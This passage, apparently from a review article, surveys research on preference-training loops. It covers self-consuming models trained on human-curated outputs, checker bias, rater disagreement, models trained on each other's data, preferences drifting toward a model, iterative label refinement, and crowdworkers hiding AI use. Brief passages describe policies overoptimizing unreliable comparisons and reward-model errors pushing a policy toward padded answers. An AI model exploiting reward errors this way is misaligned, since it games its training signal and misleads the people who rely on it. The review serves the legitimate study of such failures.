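The 63.2% is hard to compare with ordinary training because this version used the oracle's preferences on all eight answers before choosing one, while the ordinary policy got a label only on the answer it had already chosen. Real people would have to do eight times as much labeling, and the experiment does not show whether choosing the oracle's favorite would have worked as well. The policy may also have won partly through caution, since the judge's instructions penalized confident falsehoods. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it declined to answer, while the ordinary policy gave a false figure of 2%.

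A developer could use only the version without the oracle. It identified the direction of the reward model's error in about 93% of cases, but the improvement was small, with a win rate of 52.5% if ties count as half a win. All the training runs used a single random seed, and only the final layer of the reward model was trainable.

The correction also depends on accurate labels. If people overrate padded answers, a reward model that has not yet learned this preference will appear to underrate them, and the correction will push the policy toward padding.

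### Choosing among the model's own outputs

Some products collect human judgments through ordinary use. For example, an image generator might offer four pictures, and the user keeps one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model learns to imitate the outputs that people kept.

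A person who sees K outputs is assumed to pick output x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the output's reward. If K is large, each round multiplies the probability of every output x by e^(r(x)) and rescales the results to sum to one. After t rounds, the model is the same as one trained by RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model, so each extra round weakens that penalty.

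The average of e^r rises each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r\*

where r\* is the highest reward that the original model's outputs reach. Progress continues as long as outputs differ in reward, and it ends when only the top-rated ones remain. The model keeps its variety among outputs that people like equally, but loses everything they like slightly less.

Even when people label new outputs every round, a small preference can push a model almost entirely toward one answer. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and people comparing two of its outputs choose A 55% of the time when the outputs differ. If each new model trains only on the chosen outputs, A's share reaches 89% after 20 rounds and more than 99% after 50. If a tenth of each round's training data comes from the original even mix, A's share levels off at 69%. If half does, it levels off at 52%.

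Ferbach and colleagues proved that when every round of training includes original data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution and its average reward remains above the starting level. But that data also limits how far people can move the model away from its original flaws.

Real data are not much of a defense against bad-faith choices either. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) simulated users who try to steer an image model away from what other users want. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model, which was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Real data pull the model back toward the original mix of classes, which may not be the mix that honest users prefer.

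### Learning the checker's beliefs

People can also accept or reject each output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed this in a linear regression. In each round, the current model labels new inputs, and a checker accepts a label if it is close enough to the checker's own prediction. The next model trains only on the accepted labels.

Filtering with a checker helps at first because it removes much of the model's random error. In the long run, however, the model converges to the checker's judgments, whatever its starting point. A stricter checker changes only how fast this happens. If the checker is biased, the early gains level off or reverse.

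For example, suppose answer length has no effect on quality, but the checker believes its effect is +0.3, and each round closes 30% of the gap between the model and the checker. A model that starts with an estimate of +1.0 improves every round and levels off at +0.3. A model that starts at −0.4 moves to −0.19, then −0.04, then +0.06, and also levels off at +0.3. This second model is most accurate after two rounds, and further checking makes it worse.

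Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on filtered outputs, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, quality fell severely. An outside checker can thus supply a lot of information that the first dataset lacked, but a developer needs judgments from another source to notice when the model starts to absorb the checker's bias.

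### When raters disagree

Raters have different tastes, and *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds these differences to Ferbach and colleagues' model. Without original data, the loop still converges, but a tiny change in preferences can completely change the result. If a group of raters slightly prefers A to B, the model ends up producing only A, and reversing that slight preference leads it to produce only B.

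Mixing in enough original data makes the outcome stable. Zhao and colleagues proved that if people choose among K outputs and the share of original data exceeds 1 − 1/K, the loop always reaches the same result, and a small change in preferences changes that result only slightly. The threshold is 50% for two outputs and 75% for four. Exceeding it guarantees stability, but a much smaller share can be enough. In the example with a 55% preference, a 10% share led to a single stable result.

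*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* instead uses several reward functions to select the outputs. Under certain conditions, and without any real data, the model then divides its probability among the outputs that different groups favor.

Whether a minority's favorite survives depends on how the selections are combined. Suppose people choose from many candidates, and 60% of them give answer A three times as much weight as B, while the other 40% do the opposite. Zhao and colleagues model each candidate as if a different, randomly drawn person had rated it. The average weights are then 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so A eventually takes over completely. If each group instead makes its own selections, and the selections are mixed 60 to 40 for training, A settles at 70% and B at 30%. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement therefore needs to know which labels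 came from the same people.

### Models that train on each other's output

Human choices can also backfire when models exchange data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), two models train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. The experiments use reward formulas in place of people.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the simulated users of one image model preferred warm colors and those of another preferred cool colors. Each model trained on half real data and half selected outputs. The researchers then gave the warm-color model 2,000 more selected images per round, which raised the selected share to 60%. The extra images made its outputs match its users' preference better when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model. When a much larger share came from the other model, they made the match worse because many of them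 reflected the other users' preference for cool colors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the same reversal can happen when the selected data initially push a model in the right direction. In their worked example, a text model and an image model train on each other's output. Additional human selection directly adds 1 to the text model's quality and subtracts 1 from a second trait. Through feedback from the image model, losing that unit of the second trait lowers quality by 1.5, so the final change in quality is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

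The example shows that the signs can reverse, but its loop would never settle at that result. One eigenvalue of the feedback matrix is about −1.64, so each pass through both models would amplify part of any deviation. A larger simulation provides better evidence of a reversal. When the two models were strongly coupled, extra selection for one lowered the other's alignment, even though the direct effect of that selection was in the right direction.

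Labels on the wrong prompts can also fail to correct the model. Zhang and colleagues took two small language models, one for summarizing long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on the other's kind of input. Both improved on those inputs but hardly changed on their own task.

Real data help here too. If the real share is above some minimum, the two models converge, and the difference between their final alignment and that of models trained only on real data is at most proportional to the synthetic share. For preference data, recording which model wrote each answer and whose users judged it would also help, because a developer may otherwise mistake the preferences of another product's users for those of their own users.

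### Preferences that follow the model

People may come to like what a model often shows them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent users' preferences as weights on features of the output. After every round, these weights move a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

Without original data, the model and its users' preferences can reinforce each other until new labels no longer correct the model. Any output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the preferences eventually dominates, and preferences come to match it exactly. The people supplying new labels then want what the model already produces. The fixed comparisons that reveal labeler drift could expose this change, but they would not show which preferences to restore.

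In a CIFAR-10 experiment with simulated users who initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. We can learn little from these runs about changing preferences. β was only 0.01, so at least 82% of the initial preference weights remained after 20 rounds, and Ferbach and colleagues' theory predicts much the same outcome if preferences never change. Other values of β mainly changed how fast the preferences moved.

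When 90% of the training images came from an even mix of the ten classes, the shares stayed close to even from either starting point. But the even mix also limited users' influence. It gave each class 9% of the training images, so users' choices could raise a class to 19% at most.

The theorem behind this remedy is far too conservative to use for setting the share of selected outputs in the training data. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, it guarantees a single stable outcome only if that share is less than about one ten-billionth.

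Wei and colleagues therefore also looked for a cheaper mix of original images. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that images of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as images of the cheapest classes.

| Original images | Share of training data | Smallest of the four classes after 20 rounds | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
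| Even mix | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| Mix chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The chosen mix met the goal at about two-thirds the cost of the even mix that also met it. For preference training, this suggests giving extra weight to older human labels on the kinds of answer the current loop is losing. The method works only if the developer can name those kinds in advance.

### Weak or hurried judges

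Unreliable labels may still be useful if training uses them differently. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small language models supervise larger ones on math problems, database queries and safe instruction following. The small models supplied both the example answers for the initial training and the comparisons for later rounds.

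Initial training on the flawed examples produced models that were better than their supervisors but still copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then improved these models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. When the penalty for moving away from the initial model was weak, the policy overoptimized. A strong penalty prevented this but also kept the policy too close to the initial model to unlearn the copied mistakes. With perfect comparisons, DPO improved the model.

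Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to repair the example answers:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace existing answers where the judge prefers the new one. If there are too many, replace only those where the judge is most confident. In the main experiments, the limit was 15% of the examples per round.
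5. Train a new model from the original base model on the updated examples, then repeat.

In the four settings tested, ILR beat DPO when both the examples and the comparisons were unreliable. The comparisons were necessary, since replacing the same share of answers without consulting a judge made the model worse.

The researchers then repeated the test with crowdworkers. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described an actual forest missing from maps. Another worker later replaced that answer with the model's correct one.

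ILR steadily improved a 70-billion-parameter model over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then stalled, while DPO with a strong penalty improved slowly. The workers accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so ILR's gains may also shrink over time.

The crowdworker results most resemble the simulations in which the examples were poor but the comparisons were reliable. Ye and colleagues conclude that even hurried people could compare these answers fairly well. The study is therefore good evidence for using comparisons to repair bad examples, but weaker evidence about what to do when people cannot tell which answer is better.

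ILR also restarted from the base model each round, while DPO carried its weights forward. Restarting helped in experiments by Roe and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, so it may explain part of ILR's advantage. Ye and colleagues did not test RLHF with a separate reward model.

### Annotators who use AI

A label submitted from a person's account may not reflect that person's judgment. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. They cite earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a finding that 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them for open-ended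 questions.

Precautions did not solve the problem of AI use. Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken measures against it. Most of the 31 had used warnings or attention checks, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. The researchers most often recognized AI use by writing style and unusually fast completion, but neither is proof. When they suspected it, 57% of the 44 removed the answers, while 14% kept them without special treatment.

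The survey covers written answers, so its findings may not apply to preference labels. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, so workers have less reason to delegate it to an AI. But if they do, there is no text to inspect, and completion time may be the only clue. Disclosed AI assistance is different, since Liu and colleagues got their best human labels with it.

Hidden AI use by human labelers lowers the true human share. Suppose people supposedly supply half the weight in each round, but a third of their labels repeat the AI labeler's choices, errors included. The true human weight is then one third. The long-run error doubles from b to 2b, by the earlier formula for a systematic error b that builds up from round to round. Workers who use an unrelated chatbot would add that chatbot's errors instead, which may or may not be in the same direction.

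Workers who copy the AI labeler's choices also hide its errors from the developer. If the AI is wrong on 15% of pairs and a third of the human check labels repeat its choices, the measured disagreement is only 10%. If the AI's error rate rose from 10% to 15% as workers began copying at that rate, the check would show no change.
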